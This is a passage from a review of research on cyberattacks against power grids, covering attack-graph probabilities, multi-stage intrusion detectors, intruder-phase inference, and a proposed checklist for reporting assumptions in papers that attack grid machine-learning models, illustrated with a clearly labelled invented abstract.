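which treats the paths as independent. Yet they note that every path to a device ends by exploiting that device's own vulnerability. For one communications module, that last step has a probability of about 4 per cent, while the combined result is 28 per cent. If the last step either works or fails for all the paths together, the true figure cannot exceed 4 per cent. The higher figure makes sense only if each path gives the attacker a fresh, independent attempt.

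The graph's structure is more reliable than its probabilities. Fixing the vulnerability in the outer firewall removed every route from outside to the control equipment, and a single misconfigured inner firewall opened a route the design was supposed to block. Both findings would hold for any choice of probabilities, but they depend on a complete list of weaknesses. The software could not determine what an attacker would gain from 2,726 of the 3,558 vulnerabilities it classified.

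Estimates of how long each step takes can be more useful than probabilities for attacks on learned models, because the attacker may need weeks of data. In the thesis *Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, Semertzis (2021) built an attack graph of a digital substation in which each step has a range of possible completion times, depending on whether the attacker is a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. Semertzis then linked these times to a dynamic simulation of a 39-bus grid, so one study covers both the likelihood of an attack and its physical effect.

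### Detectors tested on several stages

A detector that monitors more than grid measurements may catch an intruder before any reading changes. Singh and Govindarasu (2021), in *Cyber kill chain-based hybrid intrusion detection system for smart grid*, designed one for a system that protects a wide area of the grid. The detector combines network monitoring, a model of the grid and machine learning. They tested it at Iowa State University on attacks that followed the kill chain.

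Shibbir and Tosh (2026, *ProvICS*) measured how much each kind of data contributes to detection, using a simulated chemical reactor with a real controller rather than a grid. They ran four attack campaigns with 32 events, covering 20 ATT&CK for ICS techniques. They trained the detectors only on normal operation and gave each one different data from the system.

| Data available to the detector | Events detected, out of 32 |
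|---|---|
| Process measurements | 17 |
| Control messages on the network | 22 |
| Activity on the computer and the controller | 24 |
| All three | 32 |

The detector that used only measurements missed 15 events. Some early steps, such as looking for devices on the network, need not change the process. In one campaign, an insider replaced the controller's program and falsified the sensor feedback. According to Shibbir and Tosh, the decisive actions appeared only in the records of computer and controller activity.

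The perfect score calls for some caution because an event counted as detected if any one-minute window during it was flagged as abnormal, and 1.4 per cent of normal windows were also flagged. At that rate, a 20-minute event would be counted as detected by chance about one time in four, and there would be about 20 false alarms a day. Shibbir and Tosh also tried several ways of combining the data, and a stricter one found 29 events.

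Detection still requires process data. Sen, Aust and colleagues (2024), in *On Process Awareness in Detecting Multi-stage Cyberattacks in Smart Grids*, found that detectors with process data outperformed those limited to IT data on simulated multi-stage attacks. *Sherlock* (2025), which presents a dataset for grid intrusion research, describes a compromised RTU that confirms a command but does not carry it out. The network traffic looks normal, and the problem is visible only in the state of the grid.

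A utility with alarms from several stages can also estimate how far an intruder has got. *Strategy Phasing of Cyber Attacks on Digital Substations* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines an attack graph with a hidden Markov model, which infers the intruder's current phase from the alarms. With detailed alarms, the method identified the current phase more than 96 per cent of the time and predicted the next one more than 70 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent of the alarms missing, it still usually reconstructed over 90 per cent of the phases afterwards.

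These results come from attacks that Herath and colleagues generated from the same graph, using path weights they chose. A real intruder might take a route that is not on the graph. They tested missing alarms but not false ones, which a control room would face every day.

### A reporting checklist

Most researchers who attack a grid model will never have a substation to experiment on, and many don't need one, but they can still state what their experiments assume. The following one-page checklist is a proposed way to do that.

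| Item | What the paper should state |
|---|---|
| Data source | Where the model's inputs come from, where the attacker reads them, and whether the experiment used real or simulated data |
| Write set | Which channels the attacker can change, out of how many, and at how many sites or servers, with results for at least one smaller set |
| Observation time | The number of samples the attacker needs multiplied by the interval between them, in hours or days |
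| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the grid's equations, its current layout, the alarm thresholds and the model, and the source of each |
| Tools | What the researchers built, what they tested it against, and what a real attacker would still have to build |
| Coverage codes | The code for each kill-chain phase, with the supporting sentence and the version of any ATT&CK entries |
| Claim | The strongest conclusion that the other answers support, including its conditions |

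The last item depends on the codes. If a paper assumes delivery, the success rate it reports is conditional on write access. An experiment that ends with a wrong output from the model cannot support a claim about blackouts. Any claim about an attack's likelihood requires evidence about the intrusion, such as a time or probability for each step.

The smaller write set matters because attacks can rank differently when the attacker controls fewer sensors. Observation time is the easiest item to report, since anyone who trains a substitute model already knows the number of samples.

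### The checklist applied to an invented abstract

This invented abstract describes an attack on a model that judges whether a grid is stable:

> Grid operators increasingly rely on machine learning to judge whether the grid is stable. This paper presents an attack that makes such a model accept unstable states in 96 per cent of cases on the IEEE 118-bus system. The attack needs no access to the model and evades bad-data detection. The results show that attackers could cause widespread blackouts.

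A reader can't tell from it how many readings the attacker changes or how long the preparation takes. "No access to the model" could also hide a need for the model's past outputs. The researchers' answers to the checklist might look like this:

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Data source | 400 simulated readings, which the attacker sees at the control centre |
| Write set | All 400, with an extra test on 40 readings from five substations |
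| Observation time | 20,000 snapshots at five-minute intervals, or 69 days |
| Knowledge | The grid's DC equations and the model's past verdicts, with no source given for either |
| Tools | A substitute model and a search program, tested against a DC residual check. A real attacker would also need software to alter messages |
| Stage 1 codes | Assumed for all five phases |
| Stage 2 codes | Simulated for develop, test and execute. Assumed for deliver and for install or modify |
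| Claim | An intruder with this access can change the model's verdict in a simulation |

The revised abstract uses those answers:

This paper tests an attack on a machine-learning model that classifies grid states as stable or unstable, using a simulation of the IEEE 118-bus system. The attacker knows the grid's DC equations and has collected 69 days of readings and model classifications from the control centre. An attacker who can change all 400 readings makes the model classify 96 per cent of unstable states as stable, compared with 31 per cent for an attacker who can change 40 readings from five substations. The false readings pass a DC residual test, and the paper leaves an AC test to future work. The study simulates the development, testing and execution of the attack. It assumes the intrusion and the delivery of false readings, and does not model operators' decisions or the grid's response.

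The 96 per cent figure remains, now with its conditions stated. The 31 per cent figure comes from an experiment that the researchers might not have run without the write-set item. Blackouts are no longer mentioned because the study did not simulate any.
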